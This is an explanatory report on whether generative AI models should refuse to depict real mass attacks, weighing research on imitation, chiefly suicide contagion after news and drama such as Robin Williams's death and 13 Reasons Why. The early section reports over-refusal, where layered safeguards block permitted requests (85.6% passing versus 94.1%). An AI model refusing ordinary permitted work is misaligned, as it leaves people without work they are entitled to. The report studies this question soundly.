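# Should generative models refuse to depict real attacks? The evidence on imitation

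## The question and what it takes to answer it

Generative models are AI systems that produce text, images, audio or video at a user's request. Many of them can represent a real massacre, school shooting or terrorist attack closely enough for viewers to recognise it. One argument for making them refuse is that such depictions may lead some people to imitate the attack. Here, a depiction of a real attack means any generated content, including game content, that represents an identifiable, real act of mass violence.

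Four people might ask a generator to depict the same school shooting. A news editor wants a reconstruction of how the attack unfolded, a director wants a scene for a film about the survivors, a teacher wants material for a history lesson, and an admirer of the attacker wants a heroic picture. Most people would defend only the first three requests. But all four outputs might show the same figure in the same corridor, and the request is the only information the generator has about its purpose, so an admirer can claim to be making a film.

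The worry about imitation is older than AI. The criminologist Ray Surette traces it to the 1600s in *Copycat Crime and Copycat Criminals* (2022). A 1728 pamphlet blamed *The Beggar's Opera* for turning an honest young man into a highway robber, and in the 1930s Hollywood's Hays Code required studios to present murder in a way that would not inspire imitation. The Code governed films that a few studios released to everyone, but a generative model makes a new picture for each person who asks, so its developer has to write a rule for requests.

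Refusal means a generator declines to produce what the user asked for, and it can happen at several points. Developers can train a chat model to turn down certain requests, and they can also put separate filters around the model. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, from September 2026, describes a check on the request before it reaches the image model, a monitor that examines the text and any uploaded picture, and a last check on the finished image before the user sees it. For its video generator Sora 2, OpenAI also ran filters over the output frames and a transcript of the audio.

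Extra layers of safeguards can also block more permitted requests. In tests for OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑4o System Card* (2025), adding the chat model's own refusals to the filters raised the share of results without a policy violation from 95.5% to 97.1%, but lowered the share of permitted requests that got through from 94.1% to 85.6%. Refusing a request that the developer's own rules would allow, or that does no harm, is called over-refusal. Requests to depict real attacks are especially prone to it because they have no obvious place in the rules. OpenAI sorted the test prompts for its 2026 image model into nine categories, including violence and gore, extremism, and wrongdoing, but none for depictions of real attacks. A request for one could therefore fall under several categories or none.

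### From request to act

The imitation argument depends on a chain of events. Someone requests a depiction of a real attack, the generator produces it, and that person shares it. Somebody susceptible to imitation then sees it, and seeing it changes that viewer's motive, plan or timing. Finally, the viewer carries out an attack. If any of these steps doesn't happen, the depiction has not caused an attack, even if it is distasteful.

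Sometimes the chain is shorter, because the person who makes the request is also the susceptible one and no sharing has to happen. This case is hard to study. *When severe violence becomes a script* (Mohiyeddini, 2026), a paper on mothers with psychosis who kill their children, argues that people whose state of mind already inclines them towards an act seek out accounts of it. The same could well be true of attackers. If police find generated massacre scenes on a suspect's computer, the scenes may have contributed to the plan, or the suspect may have generated them because they were already planning an attack.

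Nearly everyone who sees an attack depicted never commits one. Psychologists who study aggression use the term "script" for a stored picture of how an act unfolds, which a person can rehearse and later follow. In Mohiyeddini's account of that research, a script comes to mind more easily when exposure is recent, frequent, vivid and arousing. The person still weighs it against their own beliefs and goals before acting, and almost everybody rejects a script for killing. A generator could plausibly make exposure more frequent and vivid, since a user can request the same scene repeatedly. This is a conjecture about mechanism, and it doesn't establish how often the extra rehearsal would affect behavior.

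Refusal works on one link, the output. It prevents the exposures that would have followed from that output, except where the same people get equivalent material elsewhere. A refused user can turn to archives, another model or ordinary editing tools, and this is substitution. The arithmetic is short:

attacks prevented = E × (1 − s) × d

Here E is the number of times susceptible people would have seen the refused depictions, s is the share of those exposures that substitution replaces, and d is the average number of attacks that one exposure adds. If s is 0.9, refusal prevents a tenth as many attacks as it would without substitution. If d is zero, refusal prevents none, whatever the value of s. Research on imitation bears almost entirely on d, while E and s depend on generators and their users. The formula simplifies a little by treating substitutes as equivalent to the refused depictions.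 A refused user might settle for a cruder picture, or might find real footage, which could be worse.

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, build a framework around the same subtraction to assess marginal risk, the harm a model adds to what existing technologies already make possible. Substitution is easiest where people can download a model and run it themselves. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, point out that users can remove such a model's safeguards and its developer cannot recall it, although the largest models still take substantial computing power and skill to run.

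There is some direct evidence that banned image models remain available. In *Monet*, Wang, Xu and Lin (2026) collected 23,947 models advertised by their makers for uses that model-sharing sites prohibit or restrict. About 12% of these had been banned from their original site but were still available elsewhere. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025) also notes that some models remained available after their removal. Most of this material is sexual, though, and only about 4% of the models in the *Monet* collection fell under violence. So s is probably well above zero for a determined user, but these counts don't help estimate it for a casual user who is refused.

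### Trigger, rudder and timing

People who say that portrayals cause attacks may mean different things. A portrayal might make someone want to commit an attack who did not want to before. If someone already wanted to commit one, it might shape the attack by suggesting a target or a role to play, or it might change when the attack happens.

Surette calls media a trigger when they create a crime that would not otherwise have happened, and a rudder when they shape a crime whose motive came from somewhere else. He thinks they are more often a rudder. His definition of copycat crime covers both, because it includes any crime whose "occurrence or form" depends on media content about an earlier one. An attack that counts as a copycat might therefore still have happened without that content.

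About a quarter of the offenders in Surette's surveys say they have attempted a copycat crime, but the figure covers all types of crime. Mohiyeddini concludes from Surette's work that copying is more common in property crime, where offenders lack usable instructions, and rarer in violence that expresses a feeling or an idea, where few people have the motive. Mass attacks seem closer to expressive violence, though many also take planning.

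The benefit of refusal depends on whether depictions trigger attacks or only shape them. If they trigger attacks, a refusal at the right moment prevents an entire attack. If they only shape attacks that would happen anyway, it prevents one feature of an attack, which can still be very valuable because the form of an attack affects how many people die.

Changes in timing are usually classed as a rudder effect, meaning that media shapes an attack that would have happened anyway, but they need separate treatment because they can distort short-term counts. Suppose a news report leads someone to attack in March instead of June. Attacks will rise in the weeks after the report, but the total for the year will be the same.

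This report also distinguishes short-term contagion from copycat acts. Short-term contagion is a rise in the rate of similar acts in the days or weeks after an event or its coverage. The standard example is from *Contagion in Mass Killings and School Shootings*, in which Towers, Gomez-Lievano and colleagues (2015) fitted a model to American data and estimated that each mass killing with firearms raises the chance of another for 13 days on average. Other researchers dispute this result. A copycat act is one that the perpetrator knowingly modelled on an earlier act, however long ago that act happened. If an attacker spends years studying a massacre from the 1990s and then copies it, a count of attacks in the two weeks after the massacre would miss the copycat act. In *Assessing the contagiousness of mass shootings with nonparametric Hawkes processes*, Boyd and Molyneux (2021) make a similar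 distinction between coverage that incites others and coverage from which later shooters learn.

A study of weekly attack counts and a study of attackers' diaries can therefore reach different conclusions without either being wrong, because the first tests whether the rate of attacks rises. Diaries can show that one attacker drew on another, but they seldom show what that attacker would have done otherwise.

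Resemblance between two crimes is weaker evidence of imitation than it seems. When Surette (2015) applied a new measure to a sample of purported copycat crimes, fewer than 40% qualified. Mohiyeddini describes a 2002 Texas murder trial in which the State's expert witness testified that a television drama had aired an episode with a matching plot shortly before the killings, and the prosecution suggested that the defendant had patterned the crime on it. The episode did not exist, and an appeals court reversed the conviction in 2005.

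Mohiyeddini proposes a stricter test. Dated notes, searches or messages should show that the person picked up some rare detail of the earlier crime only after exposure, and the person's earlier state of mind should not explain the change. Few cases have records good enough to apply this test.

### Depiction, planning help and deception

Generative models can also do harm in ways that don't involve imitation, and arguments about depiction often rely on these other harms to persuade. Planning help is information that makes an attack easier to carry out, and even a plain diagram that inspires nobody could provide it. Deception is generated material that people mistake for a record of something real. It can cause panic or smear an innocent person without inspiring anyone.

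*Evaluating the Social Impact of Generative AI Systems in Systems and Society* (Solaiman, Talat and colleagues, 2023) says that violent or hateful output may hurt the people it targets, make harm seem normal, contribute to radicalisation and assist misinformation. This is a sensible checklist, but the harms it groups together need different remedies. OpenAI names more convincing deepfakes of real people, places and events as a new risk of its 2026 image model, and it attaches metadata and an invisible watermark to the output. Such labels help against deception but do little against imitation, because the admirer's heroic picture does not depend on anyone mistaking it for a photograph.

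The four requests differ in the harms they risk. The editor's reconstruction is the most likely to deceive, since someone can crop out the caption and circulate it as footage, and an exact reconstruction might also give some help in planning an attack. The heroic picture is very unlikely to do either. The case against it is that it may encourage imitation and may offend and hurt survivors and families, so the research on imitation matters most for that request.

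### Reading the numbers, and why suicide research comes in

The largest body of work on imitation concerns suicide. The World Health Organization's *Preventing suicide* (2023) refers to more than 100 studies of media reporting and suicide. No body of research that large exists for attacks, and a good part of the reason is that attacks are much rarer than suicides, which leaves fewer cases to study.

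Researchers usually express an effect as a rate ratio, the rate after exposure divided by the rate they would expect without it. *Association between suicide reporting in the media and suicide* (Niederkrotenthaler, Braun and colleagues, 2020) pooled studies of what follows news of a celebrity's suicide and found a rate ratio of 1.13, which means 13% more suicides than expected. In a country with 1,000 suicides a month, that is 130 extra deaths. Chance alone typically moves such a count by about 32 either way (the square root of 1,000, if the deaths are independent), so researchers could detect the rise. In a country with four mass attacks a month, chance typically moves the count by about two, and a 13% rise would add only about half an attack. Researchers could not distinguish a rise that small from chance unless they could pool many years of data.

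A confidence interval gives the range of values that fit the data reasonably well. If researchers repeated a study many times and calculated the usual 95% interval each time, about 95% of those intervals would contain the true value. Suppose a study finds a rate ratio of 1.20 with an interval from 1.05 to 1.37. Rises from 5% to 37% fit the data reasonably well, and no change fits badly. If the interval ran from 0.90 to 1.60, the data would be compatible with no change and also with a 60% rise. When events are rare, a result like that usually reflects too few cases, though readers often take it as proof of no effect.

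The interval accounts only for chance. Risk of bias is a reviewer's judgement of how far a study's design could have pushed its answer away from the truth, for instance by ignoring a trend that was already under way. Heterogeneity is how much pooled studies disagree beyond what chance would produce. A common measure is I², where values around 25% count as low, 50% as moderate and 75% as high. To handle weak studies, *Systematic review and meta-analyses of suicidal outcomes following fictional portrayals of suicide* first pooled only those with at most a moderate risk of bias, then repeated the calculation with the seriously doubtful ones included.

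Suicide research applies to attacks only by analogy, and Mohiyeddini gives it the same limited weight in the case of killings within families. Some of it plausibly carries over. The suicide studies are good evidence that a portrayal can change what a few people in a very large audience do, and that its content matters. The World Health Organization describes rises in suicide after prominent or detailed reports of a death, and smaller falls in suicidal thoughts after stories of people who coped with a crisis. The size of the effect may not carry over, because someone who kills strangers may have little in common with the groups the organisation lists as most susceptible, such as people with a history of suicidal behaviour and people bereaved by suicide. Most of the studies also measured news coverage that reached a whole population, rather than a single picture that one user requested.

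## Suicide after news reports

The Werther effect is a rise in suicides following a portrayal of suicide. Researchers named it after the hero of a 1774 novel by Goethe. Young men across Europe reportedly copied Werther's suicide. The best summary of the evidence on news reports is the 2020 meta-analysis by Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues, the source of the 13% figure in the previous section.

The review included 31 studies from Asia, Europe, North America and Australia. Twenty were interrupted time series, which model suicide counts over a long period, allow for trend and season, and check whether the counts jump when the news breaks. The other eleven made simpler comparisons of counts before and after. None of the 31 was rated at low risk of bias; twenty were at moderate risk and eleven at serious risk, mostly because something other than the news could have changed the counts. The main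 results use only the twenty studies at moderate risk.

| What the news reported | Deaths counted | Studies | Rate ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A celebrity's suicide | All suicides | 14 | 1.13 (1.08 to 1.18) |
| A celebrity's suicide, including the method | Suicides by that method | 11 | 1.30 (1.18 to 1.44) |
| Suicide in general, per extra article | All suicides | 5 | 1.002 (0.997 to 1.008) |

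The result for general reporting does not rule out harm from ordinary stories, because it gives the change for only one extra article. If the effects of articles multiply, ten extra articles would give a ratio of about 1.02, with a range from 0.97 to 1.08, so a rise of several percent after a busy week of coverage is possible. The five studies also mostly covered only one day ahead, and their searches included all kinds of articles about suicide, some of which may protect readers.

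The celebrity result is firmer, but the 13% rise is an average of widely varying results (I² = 83.5%). Studies of entertainers found a rise of 17%, against 8% for other celebrities, some of whom were regional politicians few people would have known. There are also signs that small studies with null results went unpublished, which would make the average too high. The estimate fell to 10% when Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues added the studies at serious risk of bias and, separately, when they kept only one of the three studies about Robin Williams. The average rise seems nearer 10% than 13%.

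### The death of Robin Williams

Robin Williams, an American actor and comedian, died by suicide on 11 August 2014, and American news outlets covered his death heavily and in detail. In *Increase in suicides the months after the death of Robin Williams*, Fink, Santaella-Tenorio and Keyes (2018) used monthly US suicide counts from January 1999 to July 2014 to predict the number of suicides from August to December. Their model predicted 16,849, but the actual number was 18,690, an excess of 1,841 and a rate ratio of 1.11. (The paper's figure of 9.85% for the increase is the excess as a share of observed deaths rather than expected ones.) The excess peaked at 586 in September and fell to about 200 by December.

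Any estimate of excess suicides depends on the forecast. An older method, which averages the same month in the years before and after, would have predicted 3,746 suicides for August instead of 3,586, cutting that month's excess from 417 to 257. Fink and colleagues supported their model by showing that it predicted the last five months of 2013 well.

The breakdown by method helps show whether portrayals trigger acts or only shape them. Suicides by the method Williams used rose 32% above the forecast, and suicides by all other methods together rose 3%. If the coverage had only steered people who would have died anyway towards one method, deaths by the other methods should have fallen by about as many as deaths by that method rose. They didn't fall, so unless something else was raising the total, some people died in those months who would otherwise have lived through them.

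Something else may well have been raising the number of suicides, though. Through 2015 the monthly counts stayed near the top of the model's 95% range. One actor's death is unlikely to have still been adding suicides sixteen months later, so some of the 1,841 excess suicides may have had another cause that was already present in 2014. But such a cause would not easily explain the timing of the jump or its concentration in one method, which are the best reason to think that much of the excess was imitation.

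Similar analyses found rises of about 10% in Canada and Australia. In *Patterns of suicide mortality in England and Wales*, however, Pitman, Fink and Whitley (2021) counted 2,051 suicides over the same five months against 1,949 expected, a difference that was not statistically significant.

That is still 5% more than expected, about half the American rise. The British numbers are also much smaller. The model's 95% range for October was 355 to 435 deaths, roughly 10% either side of the middle, so random variation in a single month could have almost hidden a rise as large as the American one. The British result is compatible with either no effect or a modest one.

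If the difference is real, Pitman and colleagues suggest several explanations, which they call speculative. Williams may have mattered less to audiences in the UK, where his film *Mrs Doubtfire* took $0.55 per head, compared with $0.84 in the US and Canada. British reporting may have been more restrained, although other British journalists criticised it sharply at the time. Suicides also rose in Canada and Australia even though reporting there had improved. Middle-aged men in Britain may also have had better access to help.

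### How long the effect lasts

Shaman, Kandula and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying suicide contagion at population scale*, borrowed a type of model from the study of infectious disease. It has three states. B is the number of people who are not thinking about suicide, and I is the number who are. R stands for the public's awareness of people who have died by suicide, which grows with each death and fades with time. The states change as follows:

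dB/dt = bN + μI − αB − λ₁B − dB

dI/dt = αB + λ₁B − μI − λ₂I − dI

dR/dt = λ₂I − κR

N is the whole population, and b and d (the coefficient, as in dB) are the ordinary birth and death rates. People start thinking about suicide at rate α for reasons that have nothing to do with contagion, and stop at rate μ. Awareness of past deaths fades at rate κ. Contagion enters through the other two rates:

λ₁ = (βI + εR)/N

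λ₂ = γ + τR/N

The first, λ₁, is the rate at which people begin to think about suicide because of others, either through the influence of people already thinking about it (β) or through awareness of someone who has died by it (ε). The second, λ₂, is the rate at which people who are thinking about suicide die by it. It combines a background rate (γ) with an increase due to awareness of earlier deaths (τ).

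Shaman and colleagues fitted the model to weekly calls to the American suicide prevention line and to national death records. They estimated that after Williams's death τ tripled, β rose about tenfold and ε rose more than a thousandfold. Most people never hear of most suicides, so ε starts very low, which makes its rise look more dramatic than it is. The pattern was similar in 2018, when the designer Kate Spade and the chef and television presenter Anthony Bourdain died three days apart, but ε and τ rose about half as much.

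In both cases the three contagion parameters were back to normal after two weeks, but deaths in the model took longer to return to normal. Daily deaths equal λ₂ × I, and I stayed high for longer because some people who had begun to think about suicide were still thinking about it after the news coverage declined. A short burst of contagion can therefore produce a longer run of deaths, which at least roughly matches the American counts.

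The two-week figure is less certain than it sounds. Shaman and colleagues interpolated monthly death records to get weekly numbers, so most of the information about timing must come from the calls. They acknowledge that calls can also rise because news reports and public campaigns tell people to ring the line.

Their model also needs a baseline level of contagion, and they assumed that contagion accounts for 10% of suicides. They based this on a study in which clusters of deaths among young people made up between 0.8% and 10.3% of suicides. They took a value near the top of that range and applied it to all ages, although a cluster is not the same as contagion. They report that changing the fixed assumptions made little difference to the pattern after the celebrity deaths. But the 10% is an input to the model, so it is not evidence of how common contagion is.

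*The Werther effect of celebrity suicides* (Ha and Yang, 2021) used daily death records from South Korea to compare the days around 13 heavily covered celebrity suicides with the rest of the period from 2005 to 2018. After adjusting for season, weather, share prices and other influences, it found that suicides were on average 19% above normal over the first 10 days, 17% over the first 20 and 14% over the first 40.

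These averages suggest that the news did not just bring deaths forward by a week or two. The total excess grew from 1.9 normal days' worth of suicides over 10 days (a 19% excess) to 3.4 over 20 days (17%) and 5.6 over 40 days (14%). If the deaths had only been moved forward by a week or two, suicides would then have fallen below normal and the total excess would have shrunk. This window is too short to detect deaths moved forward by many months.

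Ha and Yang also looked at ten celebrities who died of illness or in accidents, and suicides did not rise after those deaths. So neither grief for a famous person nor heavy coverage of a death seems to be enough to increase suicides.

### Whether more coverage means more deaths

If news reports cause suicides, suicides should rise more in places with more exposure to the reports. This pattern, called dose-response, is valuable evidence because another cause, such as a recession, could explain it only if it was also stronger in those places.

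The best-known test is Etzersdorfer, Voracek and Sonneck's *A Dose-Response Relationship Between Imitational Suicides and Newspaper Distribution*, which studied the suicide of an Austrian celebrity that the country's largest newspaper covered extensively. The newspaper reached almost half the population, but its circulation varied a lot between regions. Suicides by the celebrity's method increased from the three weeks before the coverage to the three weeks after, and they increased more where more people read the newspaper. Circulation accounted for about 40% of the variation between regions. That is a strong relationship, but it is based on about ten regions and one death, and it was only just statistically significant on a one-sided test.

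A larger Austrian study, *Role of media reports in completed and prevented suicide* (Niederkrotenthaler, Voracek and colleagues, 2010), is of limited help here. It collected 497 newspaper articles about suicide from the first half of 2005 and compared the suicide rate in the week after each article with the rate in an earlier week. The rate changed by an average of 0.22 per 100,000 in areas where the newspaper was widely read, and by 0.09 elsewhere. But the study measured the size of each change, whether the rate rose or fell, and weekly rates vary more by chance in smaller populations. Each paper's main market held at most 3.5 million people, fewer than the rest of Austria, so chance could explain much of the difference.

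The same study found that suicides tended to rise more after stories that newspapers repeated often, though the correlation was only 0.12. It detected no association with front-page placement, but only 16 of the articles were on a front page, so this is weak evidence about prominence either way.

The longest series is in *A Longitudinal Dynamic Perspective on Quality in Journalism* (Mestas and Arendt, 2023). Coders read 14,638 Austrian newspaper articles from 1819 to 1899 and recorded how much each revealed about the method, the place and the person, and how prominently the newspaper displayed it. Mestas and Arendt combined these scores with the number of articles to build a yearly index of harmful coverage. The index followed an S-shaped curve that climbed fastest in 1867. The suicide rate followed a similar curve, rising from about 4 to about 19 per 100,000 people, and climbed fastest in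 1872.

The formal tests gave less clear evidence of cause and effect than the five-year gap suggests. Past coverage helped to predict suicides about as well as past suicides helped to predict coverage, as one would expect if newspapers also report more suicides when more happen. Few articles survive from the early decades, so for their main test Mestas and Arendt used the smooth fitted curve instead of the actual yearly scores. In effect, they tested whether suicides grew fastest at about the same time as coverage. But cities, industry and many other things in Austria also grew fast in the 1860s and 1870s. The association remained after controlling for prices, democracy and civil liberties, but yearly figures from so long ago can't rule out the effects of every other change. The series is consistent with a slow effect of the press but adds only a little evidence for one.

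### Which deaths researchers choose to study

Researchers have more reason to study a famous death, and to write it up, if suicides jumped afterwards. There is some sign of this selection in the 2020 meta-analysis, where studies of a single celebrity found an average rise of 17% and studies that covered several found 8%. Selecting striking cases would produce such a gap, but Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues point out that the single celebrities were often very well-known entertainers, which could explain it without any bias.

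To avoid the problem, Fu and Chan (2013), in *A Study of the Impact of Thirteen Celebrity Suicides*, searched the archives of major South Korean newspapers and broadcasters for every suicide of a well-known entertainer from 2003 to 2009. They found 13 and tested them all in one model, counting three that occurred in the same week as one incident. Only three of the resulting 11 incidents were followed by a significant rise in suicides.

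The study would usually have missed an effect of the size that the meta-analysis found, so detecting one in only three of 11 cases is weak evidence against the Werther effect. South Korea had about 235 suicides a week in this period, so a 13% rise is about 30 deaths, and the margin of error on each estimate was roughly 40 deaths either way. The study's 11 estimates average about 25 extra deaths in the week after an incident, or 11%, which is close to the meta-analysis's 13%.

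That average depends heavily on the week in which three entertainers died, when suicides rose by 149 and stayed high for nine weeks. Without it, the average falls to about 5%. The Korean data are therefore consistent with a few deaths having a very large effect and most having little or none. An earlier review by the sociologist Steven Stack covered 55 studies of real suicides in the media, and only 36% of the findings showed an apparent Werther effect. This count has the same weakness as "three out of eleven", but it does suggest that suicides often don't rise after media coverage.

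The amount of coverage explains part of the difference between incidents. The five incidents with the least coverage, between 45 and 401 stories in the following week, were not followed by a significant rise in suicides. Above that level, more coverage did not consistently precede a rise. One death with 718 stories preceded a rise, but one with 894 did not, and neither did two of the most heavily covered deaths, with 2,290 and 2,526 stories. Fu and Chan suggest that an earlier surge may also have included people who would otherwise have died by suicide later, since suicides were, if anything, below normal when another entertainer died two months after the three.

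All these studies are limited because they count deaths but have no data on what the dead had read or watched. Fu and Chan cite a study in which researchers questioned Korean patients who had attempted suicide after a singer's death. Some 89% had seen the news, and a quarter said that it had influenced them. The singer's death was one of the eight incidents with no significant rise in the national suicide count. A population study can therefore miss influence that individuals report, although people are not always right about why they acted.

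### Stories of coping, and the deaths of villains

The Papageno effect is a fall in suicides or suicidal thoughts after portrayals of people who cope with a crisis. *Role of media reports in completed and prevented suicide* named it after a character in Mozart's *The Magic Flute* who plans to kill himself until three boys talk him out of it. The study sorted 497 articles into four groups by content. One group, about 9% of the total, mostly described people who had considered suicide and found another way to cope. It was the only group after which the suicide rate fell on average, by 0.08 per 100,000.

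The correlation behind this was weak (−0.11), and the significance tests probably overstate the evidence for it. They treat each article as independent evidence, but all the articles came from the same six months, and those from the same area and week shared a single suicide count. The study also tested dozens of features, some of which would have looked significant by chance. The fall in suicidal thoughts that the World Health Organization describes is better evidence for the Papageno effect.

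Other results cast doubt on whether adding helpful material makes coverage safe. Suicides tended to rise after articles that quoted experts or gave contact details for a support service. The researchers suspect that newspapers often put such information inside sensational stories, such as those about a suicide "epidemic". Newspapers may also turn to experts when suicides are already rising. Either way, a portrayal's effect seems to depend on the whole story, and adding a helpline number at the end may not be enough to prevent harm.

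The other suggested exception is that suicides do not rise after the death of someone widely seen as a villain, because few people identify with a villain. This would matter a great deal for attacks, since the public condemns nearly every mass attacker.

The support for it is mostly indirect. Fu and Chan offer "negative connotation" as one reason why suicides did not rise after the death with 2,526 stories, that of an actress whom the press had linked to a sex scandal. But this explains a single case after the fact, and scandal is not the same as villainy. Stories about people who killed someone else and then themselves are more relevant. The 2010 Austrian study included 95 articles on such cases, which showed no association with later suicides. *Sex and age differences in the association between routine suicide newspaper reporting* (Emura, Kanata and colleagues, 2025) compared newspaper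 reports of 676 incidents, 195 of which involved a killing, with admissions for suicide attempts at a Tokyo emergency centre. The type of incident made no detectable difference. But the admissions came from only one hospital, and routine reports about people who had not killed anyone had no clear effect in these studies either.

One case is evidence against the villain exception. Alfred Redl, deputy director of Austro-Hungarian military intelligence, died by suicide in Vienna in May 1913 amid a huge spying scandal. In *Celebrity suicide of a pre-World War 1 spy*, Arendt and Mestas used the city's death registers to count suicides before and after his death. More people died by suicide in the following weeks than in comparison periods, and the daily number rose and fell with the number of news reports. If a disgraced spy can have a Werther effect, public condemnation does not reliably prevent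 one. The villain exception is a reasonable guess about averages, but it is too weak to support an argument that depictions of hated attackers are safe.

### What carries over to attacks

The finding about detail seems the most likely to apply to attacks as well. Suicides by a reported method rise more than suicides overall, and knowing how an earlier attack was done could plausibly shape a later one too. This gives developers more reason to withhold details of how an attack was carried out than to refuse every picture of its setting or aftermath.

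The evidence on identification is less clear. *Media coverage of Robin Williams' suicide in the United States* describes the usual theory, in which some people at risk see themselves in the dead celebrity and come to view the death as a solution, or even as heroic. In South Korea, Ha and Yang found larger rises among people of the celebrity's own sex and among people aged 10 to 29, whose suicides rose by 34%. After Williams's death, however, suicides rose by similar amounts among women (about 10%) and men (about 11%), and the largest rise was among people aged 30 to 44, although Williams was 63. Emura and colleagues found no link with the age or sex of the dead.

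The important question about a heroic picture of an attacker is whether glorification itself does harm. Suicide research has tested this less than one might expect. The studies in the 2020 meta-analysis compared periods with and without a celebrity's suicide, or days with more and fewer articles. None of them rated how responsibly the news covered the death.

Far more people consider suicide than a mass attack. Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues cite a survey in which 9.4 million American adults had seriously considered suicide in the past year. The 1,841 extra deaths after Williams's suicide come to about one for every 5,000 of them. As a purely hypothetical example, if 5,000 people in a country were seriously considering a mass attack and were equally responsive, an event with the impact of Williams's death would add about one attack. One attack can kill dozens of people, so an effect far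 too small to measure could still matter. But potential attackers may well be less responsive, because an attack usually takes more preparation, which gives someone briefly shaken by the news more chances to stop.

Williams was also loved for decades before he died, whereas most attackers are unknown until coverage of the attack makes them famous. A would-be attacker who wants notoriety could find that coverage attractive even though it is hostile, and need not share the public's judgement. National suicide counts reflect how a whole population responded to a death, but the response that matters after an attack is that of the attacker's admirers, who may number a few hundred even when almost everyone else condemns the attacker.

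Finally, nearly all the rises in suicides in this research followed a sudden event that filled the news for days. Mestas and Arendt distinguish such events from the steady run of minor stories. A generated scene of a massacre from the 1990s doesn't come with days of news coverage. The nearest equivalent in suicide research is one additional ordinary article, and the estimate for its effect, a ratio of 1.002, is too imprecise to tell a small effect from none.

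## Suicide after films and television drama

A journalist who reports a suicide can choose how much to tell about a death that has already happened, while the makers of a drama also decide whether the character dies, how much of the death viewers see and how it affects the people left behind. Generated content resembles drama in this respect because the user and the model invent the scene. Studies of drama may therefore be a better guide than studies of news to the effects these choices can have.

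Fictional suicides are not an exact comparison for generated depictions of real attacks, because the attacks happened even though the depictions are invented, and real events may matter more to imitators. *Suicide in the media* (2005), Stack's review of studies of real suicides, notes that earlier reviewers thought imitation more likely to show up after real suicides than after fictional ones.

Most of the recent research concerns one series, *13 Reasons Why*, whose first season Netflix released on 31 March 2017. Its main character, a 17-year-old girl, kills herself and leaves 13 recordings for the people she blames. According to *Association Between the Release of Netflix's 13 Reasons Why and Suicide Rates* (Bridge, Greenhouse and colleagues, 2020), the makers filmed her death in graphic detail because they believed the sight of so much pain would deter viewers from suicide. Suicide prevention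 groups objected to the scene and to a plot in which asking for help is useless and the death has some good effects on other people.

In *Popular media as a double-edged sword*, Wang and Parris (2021) reviewed all 660 scenes of the season and checked the 65 that dealt with teenage suicide against the World Health Organization's advice. They praise the producers' good will but conclude that makers of such series could do more to promote professional help and protect vulnerable viewers.

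### The older television studies

*Death of a Student*, a six-part drama that German television broadcast in 1981 and again in 1982, shaped the field. The student dies in the first episode, and the rest of the series is about why. Schmidtke and Häfner studied about ten weeks around each broadcast, using records from 1976 to 1984, and found more suicides by the method the series had shown. They counted only deaths by that method, so we can't tell from their result whether more people died or some people changed method.

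British researchers mostly studied suicide attempts. In February 1986 a young female character in the BBC soap opera *EastEnders* made a potentially fatal attempt, and Platt counted similar cases at 63 hospitals. But the follow-up lasted only a week, which is very little time to distinguish an effect of the episode from ordinary variation.

Hawton and colleagues studied the effect of an episode of *Casualty*, a BBC hospital drama, that showed a near-fatal suicide attempt in November 1996. They collected cases from 49 emergency departments and psychiatric services for three weeks before the episode and three weeks after. *Towards the Influence of Media on Suicidality* (Guinovart, Cobo and colleagues, 2023) reports that cases of the kind shown rose by 17% in the first week after the episode, and that 20% of patients said the programme had influenced their decision. An earlier study of a 1993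 episode covered only Oxford.

Several other studies mixed very different stories. *The Befrienders*, a 1972 BBC series about the Samaritans, a charity that helps people in crisis, had 11 episodes, only one of which ended in a suicide. A study of American soap operas covered 15 storylines, of which two included a fatal attempt, and it followed deaths for only four days. If some of these stories did harm and others protected people, the average effect could be close to zero.

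### The pooled estimates

The 2021 paper *Systematic review and meta-analyses of suicidal outcomes following fictional portrayals of suicide* combined this work with the first studies of *13 Reasons Why*. Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues screened 3,696 records and kept 12 studies, six of suicides and six of attempts. They judged none to be at low risk of bias and only four at moderate risk.

| Outcome | Studies pooled | Rate ratio (95% interval) | I² |
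|---|---|---|---|
| Suicides | 2 at moderate risk of bias | 1.18 (1.09 to 1.27) | 29% |
| Suicides | All 6 | 1.18 (1.00 to 1.40) | 92% |
| Attempts | 2 at moderate risk of bias | 1.33 (0.84 to 2.09) | 92% |
| Attempts | All 6 | 1.25 (1.07 to 1.47) | 73% |

The estimate in the first row comes from two studies of *13 Reasons Why*, one in the United States and the other in Ontario. It looks like the strongest result and is slightly higher than the 13% rise after news of celebrity suicides, but it covers only one season of one series. The low I² means only that two studies of the same season roughly agreed.

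The second row has the same average, but this is largely coincidental. Two of the six estimates were below 1, and of the four older studies only the German one found a rise. Results also vary widely between studies (I² = 92%), so 18% is not a typical effect to expect from the next drama.

The two better studies each found some increase in suicide attempts, but their pooled result is compatible with no effect. This is because the increases differed greatly in size, and the pooling method widens the interval when results vary. All six estimates were above 1, but three were easily compatible with chance.

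There are also signs that studies with null results went unpublished, and these signs are clearer for suicides than for attempts. Niederkrotenthaler, who led the American study, was one of the two people who rated all the studies for bias. The ratings followed a published scheme, but it would have been better if someone else had rated the American study.

### The dispute over *13 Reasons Why*

Bridge and colleagues used monthly American suicide counts from 2013 to 2017. After allowing for season and the rising trend, they found that the suicide rate among 10- to 17-year-olds in April 2017, the month after the release, was 29% higher than expected (ratio 1.29, interval 1.09 to 1.53). April's rate was the highest of any month in the five years. They found no significant change among adults, and none in homicides, which they used to check for wider events that might affect both kinds of death.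 This check would miss anything that affected only teenage suicide, such as a stressful school term.

They also estimated 195 extra deaths from April to December, with an interval from 168 to 222. That interval is much too narrow. It results from treating the 195 as a plain count of deaths, when it is the difference between about 1,346 actual deaths and a forecast. A count of 1,346 typically varies by about 37 either way by chance alone, so the interval should run from about 123 to 267 even with a perfect forecast.

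Bridge and colleagues' forecast probably wasn't perfect. They estimated 58 extra deaths in April among 10- to 17-year-olds. *Association of Increased Youth Suicides in the United States* (2019), by Niederkrotenthaler, Stack and colleagues, used the same national death records but a different model, and estimated 38 among 10- to 19-year-olds, even though that age group is wider.

#### Boys and girls

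Both teams expected a larger effect among girls because the character who dies is a girl. Bridge and colleagues instead found a larger rise among boys, at 35% (interval 12% to 64%), than among girls, at 15% (interval from a fall of 11% to a rise of 50%). The two intervals overlap so much that chance could easily account for the difference, though people often describe the result as an effect on boys only. In an average month before the release, only about 36 girls of this age died by suicide, compared with 81 boys.

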